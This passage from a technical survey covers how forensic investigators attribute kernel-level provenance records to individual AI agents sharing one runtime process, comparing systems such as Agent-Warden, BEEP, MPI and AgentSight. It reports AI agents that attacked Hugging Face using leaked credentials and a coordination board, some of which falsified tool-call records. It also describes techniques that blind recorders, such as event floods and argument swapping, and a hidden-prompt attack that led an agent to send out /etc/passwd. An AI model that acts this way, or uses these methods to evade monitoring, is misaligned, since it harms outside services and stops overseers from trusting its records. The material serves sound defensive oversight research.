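The message board could also explain the apparent continuity. Agents used it to share tools and findings, so when a tool reappeared in a fresh environment, a different agent could have picked it up from the board. From the receiving end, that agent might look the same as the original one returning. The post *further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack*, an outside analysis based on public files, describes its conclusions about agent attribution as subjective and less well supported than its other findings.

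The agents chose their own names on the message board, so identifying them took some effort even with transcripts. The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived and chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent, usually the later one. If they had relied on the messages alone, they might have left out one of the main coordinators.

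That agent assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of it on. Of 30 runs that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, 9 had received an assignment that originated with that agent, directly or through others. As with R and S, identifying the agent that carried out an action does not show who asked for it. In many cases, investigators could determine both from the transcripts and messages. However, some communication was missing, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified.

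Credentials were of limited help in telling agents apart. Many of OpenAI's research workloads had shared one Artifactory credential by design, so a request made with it could be traced to that group of workloads but not to a particular run. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, before the events that led to the intrusion began on July 8, so it can't explain why Hugging Face's account describes a single agent. On Hugging Face's side, the agents used platform users' credentials that had leaked onto the internet. One agent posted 14 of them to the message board for others to use. The username on a request could therefore belong to someone who had no part in the attack, and several agents could appear under the same username.

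A credential nevertheless connected the two companies' records. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found while investigating. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been, after the attack. By July 20, OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The match connected the intrusion to OpenAI's test environment, but identifying the runs involved still required the transcripts.

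## Which lineage facts survive

The kernel's record of a shared runtime process, like the credential in the Hugging Face case, can narrow the search to a group of agents but not to a single agent. Many facts in the record are true regardless of which agent was responsible.

A fact survives in the record if it is true of every run that could have left the same record. *Byzantine Consensus in the Common Case* (2019), a paper on how computers reach agreement when some of them misbehave, defines knowledge this way. The run in which C's report used customers.csv and the run in which it didn't left identical records. The fact that "4100 wrote report.md" survives because it is true of both runs, while "report.md depends on customers.csv" is lost because it is true of only one.

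### The candidate set

For a process *p* and a time *t*, the candidate set *H*(*p*, *t*) contains every agent instance that could be acting through *p* at *t*. Throughout the worked example, *H*(4100, *t*) = {P, R, C}. From the record of e7, an investigator can conclude that either the runtime itself or one of P, R and C wrote report.md.

The runtime is on the list because it does some things for no particular agent, such as loading libraries, reading its configuration and saving session files. Suppose P and R have ended and C is the only instance left in 4100. C may have written report.md, but the runtime might also save a summary under that name at the end of every job. The record identifies C as the writer only if *H* has one member and the investigator can rule out the runtime, for example by reading its source code.

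An instance belongs in *H* until the last work it requested has finished, which can be after its control loop ends. If C's control loop ends while one of its tool functions is still running on a pool thread, 4100 can still write a file for C. An instance can also belong in *H* if its control loop runs on another machine. For example, the control loops of OpenAI's hosted subagents run on OpenAI's servers, but the local application carries out their tool calls.

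Making *H* too large is safer than making it too small. If *H* includes an instance that could not have acted, the statement that some member of *H* or the runtime wrote the file is still true, though less informative. If *H* omits the instance that did act, the statement may be false. An omission can also leave *H* with a single member and so point to the wrong agent.

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) joins an application's reports about its agents to a separate record of processes. When an agent reports a command, the system looks for matching processes that started within a set time afterwards, three seconds by default, and links the command to a process only if exactly one matches. In tests with artificial events, it correctly made no link when several processes matched. But when the true process was missing from the record and one similar process remained, it could link the command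 to the wrong one. Wong and Chen label all these links as inferred and non-causal.

The kernel cannot supply *H*, because it has no identifier for agent instances and a runtime can create or end one without a system call. The *auditctl(8)* manual page lists the fields that Linux audit rules can use to select events. These include the process, its parent, the program, the user and the login session, but not the agent. The audit log does distinguish threads. According to Red Hat, the `pid` field holds a thread ID in records that the kernel generates. But one thread can serve several agents, as the thread-pool example showed.

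*Right to History* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log of agents' actions, likewise notes that the audit system records system calls but cannot attribute them to a specific agent's action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes a layer for managing agents on top of an existing operating system. This layer would have to pass stable identifiers into tool processes and logs, because kernel events do not automatically map to agents' actions.

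An investigator must therefore get *H* from somewhere else. The best source is a log in which the runtime records when it created and ended each instance. A configuration file may help less. If it limits the runtime to three agents at a time, for example, the investigator learns roughly how large *H* can be but not which instances it contains.

### Facts that survive, weaken or disappear

A sample record in Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* shows how much the kernel can supply without *H*. A user tried to read a remote-login service's configuration file with `cat`, and the kernel refused permission. The kernel recorded the time to the millisecond, the process and its parent, the user who logged in, the login session, the program's path, the working directory and the error code. It would record the same details for an agent's command, even if the agent's framework logged nothing. But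 the user and session would not distinguish P, R and C, because all three run under the same login.

The following table sorts the facts of the worked example by what happens to them in the kernel's record.

| Fact | In the example | In the kernel's record |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | 4100 wrote report.md at e7 | Survives |
| Program and arguments | 4127 ran the test program with particular arguments | Survives |
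| Direct descent | 4100 started 4127 | Survives |
| Files that a process touched | 4203 wrote result.json | Survives |
| Agent behind an event in 4100 | P, R, C or the runtime caused e7 | Survives as a set of suspects |
| Agent behind a child process | P, R, C or the runtime started 4127 | Survives as a set of suspects |
| Program that requested a container | 4100 or another client of the daemon requested R's container | Survives as a set of suspects |
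| Sources of an output | report.md may depend on customers.csv, settings.yaml or the model's replies | Survives as a set of possible sources |
| Which single instance acted | C, not R, wrote report.md | Lost |
| On whose request | Whether P told C to write the report | Lost |
| From which context | What C's context contained when the model requested the test run | Lost |
| Flow in memory | Whether R passed a customer's name to C | Lost |

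Some facts in the upper rows depend on how the recorder works. The audit system's file watches use the access that a program requests when it opens a file. They do not log every read and write, which would overwhelm the log, according to *auditctl(8)*. An investigator might therefore learn that 4100 opened customers.csv for reading at e1, but not how much of the file it then read, if any.

Recorded arguments can also be wrong. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on recorders that copy a system call's arguments as the call begins. The program changes a filename in its memory after the recorder has copied it but before the kernel uses it, so the log contains a harmless name and the kernel opens a different file. In Linux 6.14, 282 of 407 system calls take at least one argument that points to the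 program's memory. Recorders that use the kernel's later security checks resist the attack because the kernel has by then made its own copy of the arguments. The attack matters mainly when an agent runs hostile code, since an ordinary test run would not deliberately change arguments after they are recorded.

The sets of suspects for different events may be linked, so identifying the agent behind one event can also identify the agent behind others. If a log entry connects C to e4, the processes that the test run started can also be attributed to C, unless another agent later sent work to one of them. The entry does not identify the agent behind e7, although e4 and e7 both carry PID 4100.

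The record gives only an upper limit on flow in memory, set by the conservative rule. Memory tracing could rule out many of the possible flows, but the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) reports that tracing makes programs run 2 to 10 times slower, or worse.

### What an agent did not do

To clear an agent R of suspicion, investigators can list every process through which R could have acted, that is, every *p* for which R was in the candidate set *H*(*p*, *t*) at some time during the run. If none of these processes opened a file, R did not open it on this machine.

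The record can show that no agent opened a file, even if it cannot tell the agents apart. Suppose payroll.csv sits in the same folder as customers.csv, and neither process 4100 nor any other process the agents could use ever opened it. One search of the record then rules out P, R and C. The same search fails for settings.yaml because process 4100 opened that file at e2. The runtime opened it only for C, but the record cannot rule out R or P.

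The order of events can rule out influence too. Process 4100 wrote report.md at e7 and first contacted S at e8, so nothing S sent back could have affected the report. This holds even though the investigator cannot tell which agent contacted S, but it assumes that S had no earlier contact with any of the agents.

To show that R did not open a file, an investigator needs a full list of the processes R could have used. R acts through processes 4100 and 4203, which the process tree does not connect, so an investigator who searched only 4100 and its descendants could clear R of something it did in its container. The list should also include any service R could have asked to open the file, such as a web server left running by an earlier command. If the list may be incomplete, it is safer to check whether any process on the machine opened the file. The search must also cover the file's other paths,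 such as its path inside a container.

The claim that R did not open payroll.csv here also does not imply that R knew nothing of the file's contents. A process can use a file without opening it if its parent opened the file first and passed it on. R could also learn the contents from another agent, or from a model service to which somebody had uploaded the file earlier.

The hardest requirement is complete capture. Positive facts are fairly robust to lost events because the remaining records are still correct, but a negative fact is inferred from the absence of a record, so a lost event can make it wrong. Houssel and colleagues tested five open-source provenance systems on workloads with a known number of events, such as 50,000 process creations. The four systems that build provenance graphs lost 90 to 100% of events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, which writes a stream of system calls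 without building a graph, lost none. They also found that none of the tools they surveyed checks whether the events it monitors are enough for a complete account.

A recorder can also lose events during an attack. In *No Provenance Left Behind*, Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025) ran Sysdig, a widely used recorder, on a machine with Linux's default scheduler. They scanned the `/usr` directory with five threads, which produced events faster than Sysdig could store them, while they compressed a folder of secret files and uploaded it. Sysdig lost nearly all the events from that period, and the resulting graph contained no trace of the theft. In their wider tests, standard schedulers led to losses of 39 to 98%, but they observed no loss with a scheduler they designed to prevent it. They present the scan as an attack, but a coding agent searching a large folder might accidentally produce a similar flood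 of events.

A short calculation shows how much the loss rate matters. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that R opened payroll.csv exactly once, and then finds no such event. If the recorder loses a fraction *ℓ* of events at random and never invents any, the chance that R opened the file is now

*ℓ* / (1 + *ℓ*).

The chance falls from 50% to about 1% if the loss rate is 1%, but only to about 49% if the loss rate is 95%, so in the second case the search provides almost no evidence.

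These loss rates come from deliberately heavy loads, and a quiet agent session may lose nothing. An investigator can check this on Linux, because the audit system counts the records it discards when its queue overflows. An administrator can also set it to halt the machine when that happens. But the count does not include events that no rule selected. For example, programs can submit file operations through io_uring, a Linux interface for batches of requests, and the audit system has a separate list of rules for it.

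A recorder that takes periodic snapshots of running processes, such as ExecWeave's portable collector, can miss a command that starts and ends between two snapshots. Wong and Chen therefore warn that a missing event does not prove that nothing happened. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* points out that if one event in the middle of a longer chain is missing, an important flow of data may go undetected.

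### Agent-Warden's rules

Agent-Warden, which marks an agent's root process and spreads the mark, is designed to keep one kind of fact that is easy to lose: descent that passes through a file. Cui and colleagues give every process and file a value *τ*, which is 1 if it has the mark and 0 if it does not. When an event carries influence from *u* to *v*, the update is

*τ*(*v*) ← *τ*(*v*) ∨ *τ*(*u*),

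where ∨ means "or". The mark can spread, but this update never removes it. Four rules determine which events carry it:

1. A child process inherits the mark from its parent, and a process keeps its mark when it runs a new program through exec.
2. A marked process passes the mark to a regular file when it successfully writes to it.
3. An unmarked process receives the mark when it successfully reads a marked file.
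4. When a marked child process exits, its parent receives the mark.

The exit rule covers short-lived helpers. A script often starts a program, collects its output through a pipe and continues. Agent-Warden does not monitor pipes, so it keeps the connection by passing the helper's mark to its parent when the helper exits. This also marks parents that did not use the helper's output, but Cui and colleagues accept these false connections to avoid losing true ones. A renamed file keeps its mark because the mark belongs to the file's inode, not its name.

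In the worked example, someone would mark process 4100 at the start. Process 4127 would inherit the mark at e4, and report.md would receive it at e7. Both input files would stay unmarked because 4100 only read them. Process 4203 and result.json would also stay unmarked, although they belong to R, because 4100 requested the container through a socket and Agent-Warden does not follow sockets. However, if 4203 read a script that 4100 had written to a shared folder, the read rule would mark 4203.

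Cui and colleagues built two versions of the mechanism. Warden-Hash keeps the marks in a table indexed by PID, which suits older kernels. Warden-Local attaches each mark to the kernel's own data structure for the process or file, so the kernel deletes the mark along with the structure.

### The test against Langfuse

In Cui and colleagues' test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and a monitoring script then started the program `cat` to read it. The read rule marked `cat`, and the exit rule passed the mark to the monitoring script. Agent-Warden could connect the agent to a later write to the monitor's log only because both rules applied.

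Langfuse can join the traces of separate programs if they pass a shared identifier to each other. It did not record this connection because the only link was an ordinary file and nobody had instrumented the monitoring script. Cui and colleagues are right to attribute the difference to which parts were instrumented, and not to treat Langfuse as a competitor in speed.

Both versions ran 30 times on an x86-64 machine and 30 times on an ARM64 machine, and all 120 runs succeeded. With 30 runs per configuration, the true failure rate in each could still be as high as about 10%. Cui and colleagues checked the graphs by hand for the behaviour they expected, but did not measure how often the rules mark processes unrelated to the agent.

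To measure the monitoring overhead, they ran 1,000 cycles of starting processes, running commands, and reading, writing and renaming files. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the increase over an unmonitored system across 90 rounds.

| Machine | Version | Running time | System CPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | Warden-Hash | 0.2 ± 1.2% | 0.6 ± 3.1% |
| x86-64 | Warden-Local | 1.1 ± 1.4% | 2.5 ± 3.3% |
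| ARM64 | Warden-Hash | 3.5 ± 0.4% | 3.7 ± 0.8% |
| ARM64 | Warden-Local | 3.5 ± 0.4% | 3.7 ± 0.8% |

On the x86-64 machine, the rounds varied by more than the average overhead of monitoring, so the table gives little reason to choose either version for speed. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less than this workload, which does almost nothing except make system calls.

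Besides pipes and sockets, Agent-Warden does not follow memory-mapped files, memory that processes share, or operations submitted through io_uring. Its marks on files last only as long as the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory. A restart erases them, and a memory shortage can too. In the experiment, the mark was still there when an independent process tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended. An investigation into a leaked file may begin weeks later, when the marks might be gone, although the edges that Agent-Warden has already sent to its log could remain.

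The exit rule also causes a problem when a process outlives its parent, such as a web server that C's test run leaves behind. When the server exits, its mark can pass to its new parent, which may be systemd, the service manager that usually runs as process 1. Cui and colleagues mention this case but leave it for later work. Under the first rule, every service that systemd started afterwards would inherit the mark, and within a few hours the mark might distinguish very little.

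### Descent from the runtime, but not from an agent

Suppose an email program, process 4400, reads report.md an hour after e7 and sends it to someone outside the company. The process tree does not connect 4400 to 4100. Agent-Warden would supply the path from 4100 to report.md to 4400, so the investigator would learn that the email's contents may have come from the agents' runtime.

The path cannot lead further back than process 4100. All threads in that process share one mark, so report.md would have received the same mark if R or P had caused the write. The candidates behind the email are therefore the same as for e7: P, R, C and the runtime. Tracking the file for longer, or through more readers, adds later events to the path but does not change this set.

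Replacing each yes-or-no mark with a set of agents' names would not help on its own. Process 4100 would carry {P, R, C}, so every file it wrote would carry all three names. To put only C's name on report.md, the recorder would have to know that 4100 was acting for C at that moment, and the kernel does not have that information. The rules would work well with such names if they started from a process that served only one agent. For example, if someone gave 4127 the mark {C} at e4, the files that the test run wrote would carry only C's name.

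Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentLoupe* that ordinary whole-system provenance represents an agent's entire session as one node. AgentLoupe uses more detailed marks. It reads prompts just before the program encrypts them and gives each independent prompt a new number. It attaches the number to the thread that sent the prompt and passes it to child processes, files and sockets. In one test, an agent installed a command for the system's scheduler to run every hour. When the scheduler ran the command outside the agent's process tree, AgentLoupe traced it back to the exchange with the model that had produced it.

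The thread does not reliably identify the agent in process 4100, because R and C can share one. Suppose R sends a prompt, which gets number 1, and C then sends another from the same thread, which gets number 2. When R's reply arrives, the thread requests R's container. The thread's latest number is 2, and AgentLoupe does not let an older number replace a newer one. Based on Bao and colleagues' description of the design, R's request would probably carry the number of C's prompt. They tested AgentLoupe with sessions of Claude Code, not with several agents on one thread, and they have not yet measured how often its numbers are wrong. For an investigator of process 4100, a wrong number would be worse than Agent-Warden's single mark, which does not rule out R.

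## Splitting one process's record into units

The candidate set for process 4100 stays at P, R and C as long as the provenance graph has a single node for the process. Execution partitioning replaces that node with several execution units, each covering the part of the process's run that serves one task. An analyst then applies the conservative rule to each unit separately, so an output depends on what its own unit read earlier and on anything that reached the unit from other units. Researchers developed the method for browsers and servers, where one process handles many unrelated pages or requests.

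*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for language-model agents, uses "execution units" in a second sense, to mean the steps in an agent's own log, such as tool calls and delegations.

### Units from event-handling loops

Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running Linux programs (51 servers and 43 programs with a user interface) and found that all of them use a loop that waits for an event and then handles it. Their partitioning system, BEEP, treats each iteration of this loop as a unit. It works on compiled programs without their source code.

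To find the loops, Lee and colleagues run a program on one to three typical workloads while a tool logs every loop iteration and system call. BEEP keeps a loop if it is at the top level of the program or directly inside a top-level loop, and if it makes system calls for input or output. Firefox has 25,564 loops, of which 1,863 pass the first test and nine pass both. The second level matters in the email program Pine because the outer loop starts a new iteration only when the user changes screens, while an inner loop handles individual messages. With the outer loop alone, a saved message would appear to depend on every message opened on the same screen.

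BEEP then rewrites the program so that it leaves a marker in the audit log each time one of these loops starts an iteration. The marker is a call to `kill`, the system call for sending signals, with special arguments that identify the loop, the iteration and the level of nesting. The audit system adds the identifier of the calling thread. The next marker from the same loop ends the unit, so BEEP does not need a separate end marker.

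One unit often does only part of a job. In Apache, a listener thread accepts a connection and puts it on a queue in memory, and a worker thread takes it from the queue and answers the request. BEEP therefore also marks the write to the queue entry and the later read. Marking every memory access that crosses units would connect nearly all the units. Apache's worker threads, for example, all update the same log buffer. BEEP keeps an instruction only if it accesses a different object in each unit of its loop and the object carries data between units. Instructions that access queue entries pass this test because each entry belongs to one request, but those that update the shared log buffer fail. In Firefox, 671 instructions can carry data between units. Twelve pass the test, and BEEP marks only two of them because the others would duplicate their links.

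To build the graph, BEEP reads the log backward from a suspicious event. If an Apache worker wrote a suspicious file, BEEP adds the files and sockets that the worker read earlier in the same unit. It also notes the memory address of the queue entry and searches for the write to that address, which leads to the listener's unit and the connection it accepted. The listener's other connections stay out of the graph.

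In Lee and colleagues' malicious-download case, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the email that led to the download. They also traced back 100 files chosen at random from a day of ordinary use, and BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller than those from the system-call log. They compared only the sizes of these graphs, however, and a graph can also shrink because it has lost true links. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and increased the size of the audit log by 0.6 to 37.1%, with Firefox at the upper end.

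That risk depends on the training runs. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with fewer inputs, which for Apache covered 21% of the program's instructions instead of 48%. BEEP found the same loops and its markers worked equally well, so they concluded that coverage has little effect. Ma and colleagues found failures in interactive programs, where users can combine actions in many more ways. Besides the broken Firefox chain, they simulated the leak of a design made in the drawing program TuxPaint. BEEP's graph had 1,832 nodes but lacked the link from the design to the leaked copy, because the training had not included some of the editing actions. They chose this case themselves, so it shows that BEEP can miss a link, but not how often it does.

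### Units from annotated data structures

Loop iterations can also be too small. In Firefox, moving the mouse over a link starts a new iteration. The file-sharing program Transmission wakes up every second, so one download can take thousands of units. Ma and colleagues argue that a task usually corresponds to a data structure in the program, such as the object for a browser tab, and that a developer can point it out. Their system, MPI, uses four kinds of annotation in the source code:

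- An identifier distinguishes one unit from another, such as the ID of a tab.
- An indicator is a variable that changes when the program may have switched to another unit.
- A delegator is an object that represents a job for another thread.
- A channel is a variable through which units exchange data, such as the internal clipboard of the text editor Vim.

The compiler finds the places in the program that these annotations affect and inserts the necessary code. While the program runs, each thread keeps the identifier of its current unit in memory. When one thread creates a job for another, MPI stores the current identifier with the job, and the second thread adopts that identifier when it starts the job. Firefox needs this because its network and image-decoding threads work for several tabs in turn. MPI writes a marker just before a system call, and only if the unit has changed since the last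 marker, so a mouse movement that causes no system call leaves nothing in the log.

Ma and colleagues counted the annotations for ten programs, each of which needed between 4 and 36. Firefox, with about 8 million lines of code, needed 36, which the compiler turned into 6,867 changes to the program. A profiling tool suggests which structures to annotate. It ranked the right one first in 42 of 52 cases, and choosing the annotations took minutes to hours. But MPI needs the program's source code.

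In 13 attack cases, MPI produced a quarter as many units as BEEP. The graphs shrank much less, to an average of 92% of BEEP's nodes and 83% of its edges, because BEEP's graphs for these attacks were already small. In the TuxPaint case, MPI's graph had 152 nodes and included the missing link. Most programs ran less than 1% slower. Firefox's audit log grew by 18.2% with MPI and 42.2% with BEEP.

Ma and colleagues also tested MPI with ProTracer, an earlier provenance recorder that normally uses BEEP's units. ProTracer discards redundant events within a unit, such as repeated reads of the same file, so larger units let it discard more. Its log for Firefox fell from 593 MB with BEEP's units to 229 MB with MPI's.

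A developer can annotate several structures in the same program, and an investigator can then choose among them. For a file server that had exposed classified files, BEEP's graph had 962 nodes, with one unit per command. MPI's graph had 224 nodes with one unit per connection and 78 with one per user. The per-user graph suited an investigator who wanted to know which people had downloaded the files, since the same person could connect from several addresses.

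### Dependences found inside the application

*TRACE* (Irshad, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2021) keeps loop iterations as units but changes how it detects dependences between them. It analyses the program's code to find data structures that several threads share, so this step doesn't rely on training runs.

In the first version, Firefox logged its reads and writes of the shared structures as markers, and analysts had to match them afterwards. These markers made up 96% of all system calls in a test that opened Firefox 100 times, and the test took 133 minutes. In later versions, code inside Firefox matched the reads to the writes and logged only confirmed dependences, keeping just the last one between any two units. In the final version, markers made up 13% of system calls and the test took 9 minutes, although other changes to TRACE and a newer version of Firefox also affected these figures.

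On three browser benchmarks, the average slowdown fell from 452% to 18%, and log growth fell from 3,984% to 10%. An 18% slowdown is still much larger than BEEP's, but Lee and colleagues measured BEEP with an older Firefox and a different benchmark. Irshad and colleagues judged TRACE by how many stages of simulated attacks it captured. They don't compare graph sizes with and without units, so it is hard to separate the units' contribution from that of the rest of the system.

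### Choosing a unit for agents

An agent already has a control loop, so one turn of that loop seems a natural unit. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) defines a turn as one model call plus the tool execution it requests. An analyst could also use a smaller unit, such as the tool call, or a larger one, such as the whole agent instance.

In the worked example, C reads settings.yaml in one tool call and writes report.md with another in a later turn. C's context links the two calls. Splitting the record into independent turns or tool calls would lose that link. Unlike a web server's requests, which usually have little to do with each other, an agent's turns normally build on the previous ones.

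BEEP's memory markers would probably not restore the link. In a typical runtime, the same code reads and extends the same list of messages in every turn. BEEP rejects code that accesses one object in many units, such as the code for Apache's log buffer, so it would reject this code too. That rule works for servers, where data that persists across requests is mostly bookkeeping, but for agents it would remove the main route by which one turn influences the next.

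An analyst could instead connect each turn to all earlier turns of the same instance, but this gives the same result as treating the instance as one unit. Suppose C runs for ten turns, and in each turn it reads one file and then writes another. The conservative rule gives 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 links for the whole instance. Treating the turns as independent gives only 10 links and could miss up to 45 true ones. Connecting the turns through the context gives 55 again.

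The instance is therefore the safer unit for tracing where an output came from. Splitting the record by instance still removes most of the false links in a busy process. In the earlier calculation with 20 agents that share nothing, it reduces 20,000 links to 1,000.

Some of the remaining links may also be false, especially in an instance that runs for days. *Agent libOS* records which stored objects its runtime included in the context for each model call and which it left out. An analyst could use such a list to remove links, provided that no summary of an omitted object remained in the context. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue that a shared context creates a worse dependence explosion than the one BEEP addressed, because every word in it could influence every later action. They propose splitting the context by source, using text similarity to choose which sources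 to investigate, and then replaying the run without a given source to see whether the outcome changes. They accept only the replay as evidence of a cause.

The tool call is more useful for finding out which request started a process, such as the test run at e4. A turn may be too large for this because some agents can run several tool calls at once. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Claude Code and Codex can do so, whereas Mini-SWE-Agent has no mechanism for concurrency. MPI supports several kinds of unit, so a developer could annotate both the instance and the tool call. An investigator could then use the instance to trace files and the tool call to trace processes.

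### When agents take turns on one thread

BEEP assigns each event to the latest marker on its thread. This works for an Apache worker because the worker finishes one request before it takes another and does nothing else while it waits. In an event loop, however, other agents run on the same thread while one agent waits, so the latest marker may belong to a different agent from the one that caused the event.

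The table shows one possible order of e1, e2 and e7 on a single thread, leaving out the other events. The runtime writes a marker whenever an agent starts a turn. R1 and R2 are R's first and second turns, and C1 and C2 are C's.

| Step | What happens | Latest marker | Agent according to the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C starts a turn and waits for the model | C1 | C |
| 2 | R starts a turn and waits for the model | R1 | R |
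| 3 | R resumes and reads customers.csv (e1) | R1 | R |
| 4 | C resumes and reads settings.yaml (e2) | R1 | R, wrongly |
| 5 | C starts a turn and waits for the model | C2 | C |
| 6 | R starts a turn and waits for the model | R2 | R |
| 7 | C resumes and writes report.md (e7) | R2 | R, wrongly |

The markers assign all three file events to R. If the analyst combines R's turns into one unit, report.md depends on both customers.csv and settings.yaml, as it did when the whole process was one unit. The graph also names the wrong agent as the writer. If the analyst keeps the turns separate, report.md depends on neither file.

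Adding an end marker to each turn would help only a little. At step 4, both C1 and R1 have started and neither has ended, so the analyst could narrow the candidates for e2 to R and C but could not choose between them.

Treating each iteration of Python's event loop as a unit would fail too. One iteration runs every task that is ready, so the reads at e1 and e2 can fall in the same unit while the write at e7 falls in a later one. If the later unit depends on the earlier one, the record then links the write to both files.

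MPI's model fits better because it follows an object instead of a position in a loop. Suppose a developer annotates the object for an agent instance. At step 4, the current instance changes from R to C even though no turn begins, and MPI would write a marker for C just before the read of settings.yaml. It would do the same before the write at step 7. Both events then belong to C, so report.md depends on settings.yaml but not on customers.csv.

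Ma and colleagues describe a similar case in which one unit reads index.html, a second unit reads about.html, and the first unit then sends data over a socket. MPI joins the first unit's two stretches because they have the same identifier, and it leaves about.html out of the graph.

### What to mark at each switch

MPI's annotations have direct counterparts in process 4100:

| Annotation | Counterpart in process 4100 |
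|---|---|
| Identifier | The ID of an agent instance |
| Indicator | The variable that holds the instance now running on a thread |
| Delegator | A job that an agent sends to the thread pool |
| Channel | A message queue or variable that agents share |

The identifier has to belong to the agent instance, because agent definitions and event-loop tasks don't match instances one to one.

At each switch, the runtime must mark which instance is now running and on which thread, before that thread makes another system call. It must do this whenever an agent resumes after waiting, as well as when a turn begins. It must also mark when no agent is running. Otherwise, if the runtime saved a session file just after C paused, the record would attribute the write to C.

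A pool thread must take the instance's ID from each job and clear it when the job ends. In the earlier thread-pool example, both of C's events would then be recorded under C's ID, even though different threads carried them out.

The shared connection at e3 is harder to attribute because the event loop may read data for R and C in one system call, before it determines which agent to resume. MPI allows only one current instance per thread, so neither ID would be right. The runtime could mark the read as belonging to both agents, then mark each reply separately on delivery.

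MPI limits how much switches add to the log by writing at most one switch marker before each system call, so these markers can at most double the number of calls. Channel markers are additional.

The smaller graph's reliability depends on the channel markers. If the runtime marks only the switches, the graph links report.md to settings.yaml alone in the two earlier runs that share a system-call record, which is wrong for the run in which R shared the customer's name. Treating the whole process as one unit would have kept customers.csv as a possible source. A marker on the framework's message function would record the transfer, but two agents could also share data through an ordinary variable that nobody had annotated. An investigator who needs to rule out a leak should therefore keep the graph for the whole process as an upper limit on the possible sources.

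MPI and BEEP would also both have trouble with Python. MPI inserts its code when a program is compiled, and Ma and colleagues note that it cannot find units inside code that a program loads as it runs. They accept this for Firefox because Firefox's own compiled code already determines which tab a web page's script belongs to. In process 4100, however, the agent framework itself is Python code that an interpreter runs, so its developers would probably have to add the markers themselves. BEEP cannot separate the agents by accepting or rejecting individual instructions, because the interpreter uses the same compiled instructions to handle every agent's objects.

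As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of BEEP's or MPI's method on an agent runtime, so their accuracy there is unknown. The closest system is Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe, whose prompt numbers are similar to MPI's identifiers. It attaches each number to both the thread and the encrypted connection, without changing the agent's source code. But AgentLoupe has no equivalent of MPI's indicator, so it doesn't mark the switch when an agent resumes without sending a new prompt.

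## Inferring the agent from model traffic and timing

Marking every switch requires changes to the agent runtime, which an investigator often can't make because the agent is a closed commercial program. The investigator can instead leave the program unchanged and examine the instructions in the model's replies to each agent. If a reply contains an instruction to run tests and process 4100 starts a test run a moment later, the reply probably caused that run. The main attempt to use this kind of evidence is AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues described in August 2025.

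### How AgentSight joins replies to events

Model traffic is encrypted on the network, but the program has the plain text just before encryption and just after decryption. AgentSight copies the prompts and replies at these points, using eBPF to attach probes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions that encrypt and decrypt the text in libraries such as OpenSSL. Many replies arrive in pieces as the model generates them, so AgentSight also reassembles them.

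Like Agent-Warden, AgentSight records kernel events with eBPF. Its probes cover process creation, file opens, network connections and other selected system calls. A filter in the kernel passes on only the events of the agent's process and its descendants. AgentSight then links these events to replies using three kinds of evidence:

- Process descent connects a child process's actions to the agent process that started it.
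- Timing connects an event to a reply that arrived shortly before it, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Argument matching connects a filename, URL or command in a reply to the same text in the arguments of a later system call.

A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the resulting trace and returns a written explanation with a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues claim that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". This is too strong, since a reply can precede an event and mention the same file by coincidence. They also give no rule for when two replies fit the same event. In the worked example, process descent cannot separate P, R and C, so attribution would depend on timing and arguments alone.

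### What the evaluation measured

Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead of monitoring Claude Code with AgentSight. They ran each of three tasks on a tutorial repository three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
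| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase is 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied. A model's response time can easily change by a second between runs, so the 1.1-second difference in the coding task could be partly chance. The overhead is probably small, but nine pairs of runs are too few to measure it to a tenth of a percent.

The AgentSight paper also describes three case studies. In one, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists user accounts, and send it to another server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. The merged trace is much easier to read, but the reduction does not show that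 AgentSight grouped the events correctly. In another case, an agent kept repeating a failed web search, and the second model traced the problem to a persistent tool error.

In the most relevant case, six Claude Code subagents worked on a software project, and the trace contained 3,153 events after AgentSight joined the two streams. Zheng and colleagues found that locked files sometimes made the frontend and test agents wait for each other and retry. They do not explain how they divided the events among the six agents or report how accurate the division was. Measuring that accuracy would require a runtime that logs which agent made each tool call, with the log hidden from AgentSight until the comparison.

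### Sessions and subagents in later versions

AgentSight's 2026 releases make more use of files that the agents write themselves. According to Zheng and colleagues' documentation for version 1.0.29, the tool can show live and saved sessions by reading the session files of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. It can also export captured model calls in OpenTelemetry's format.

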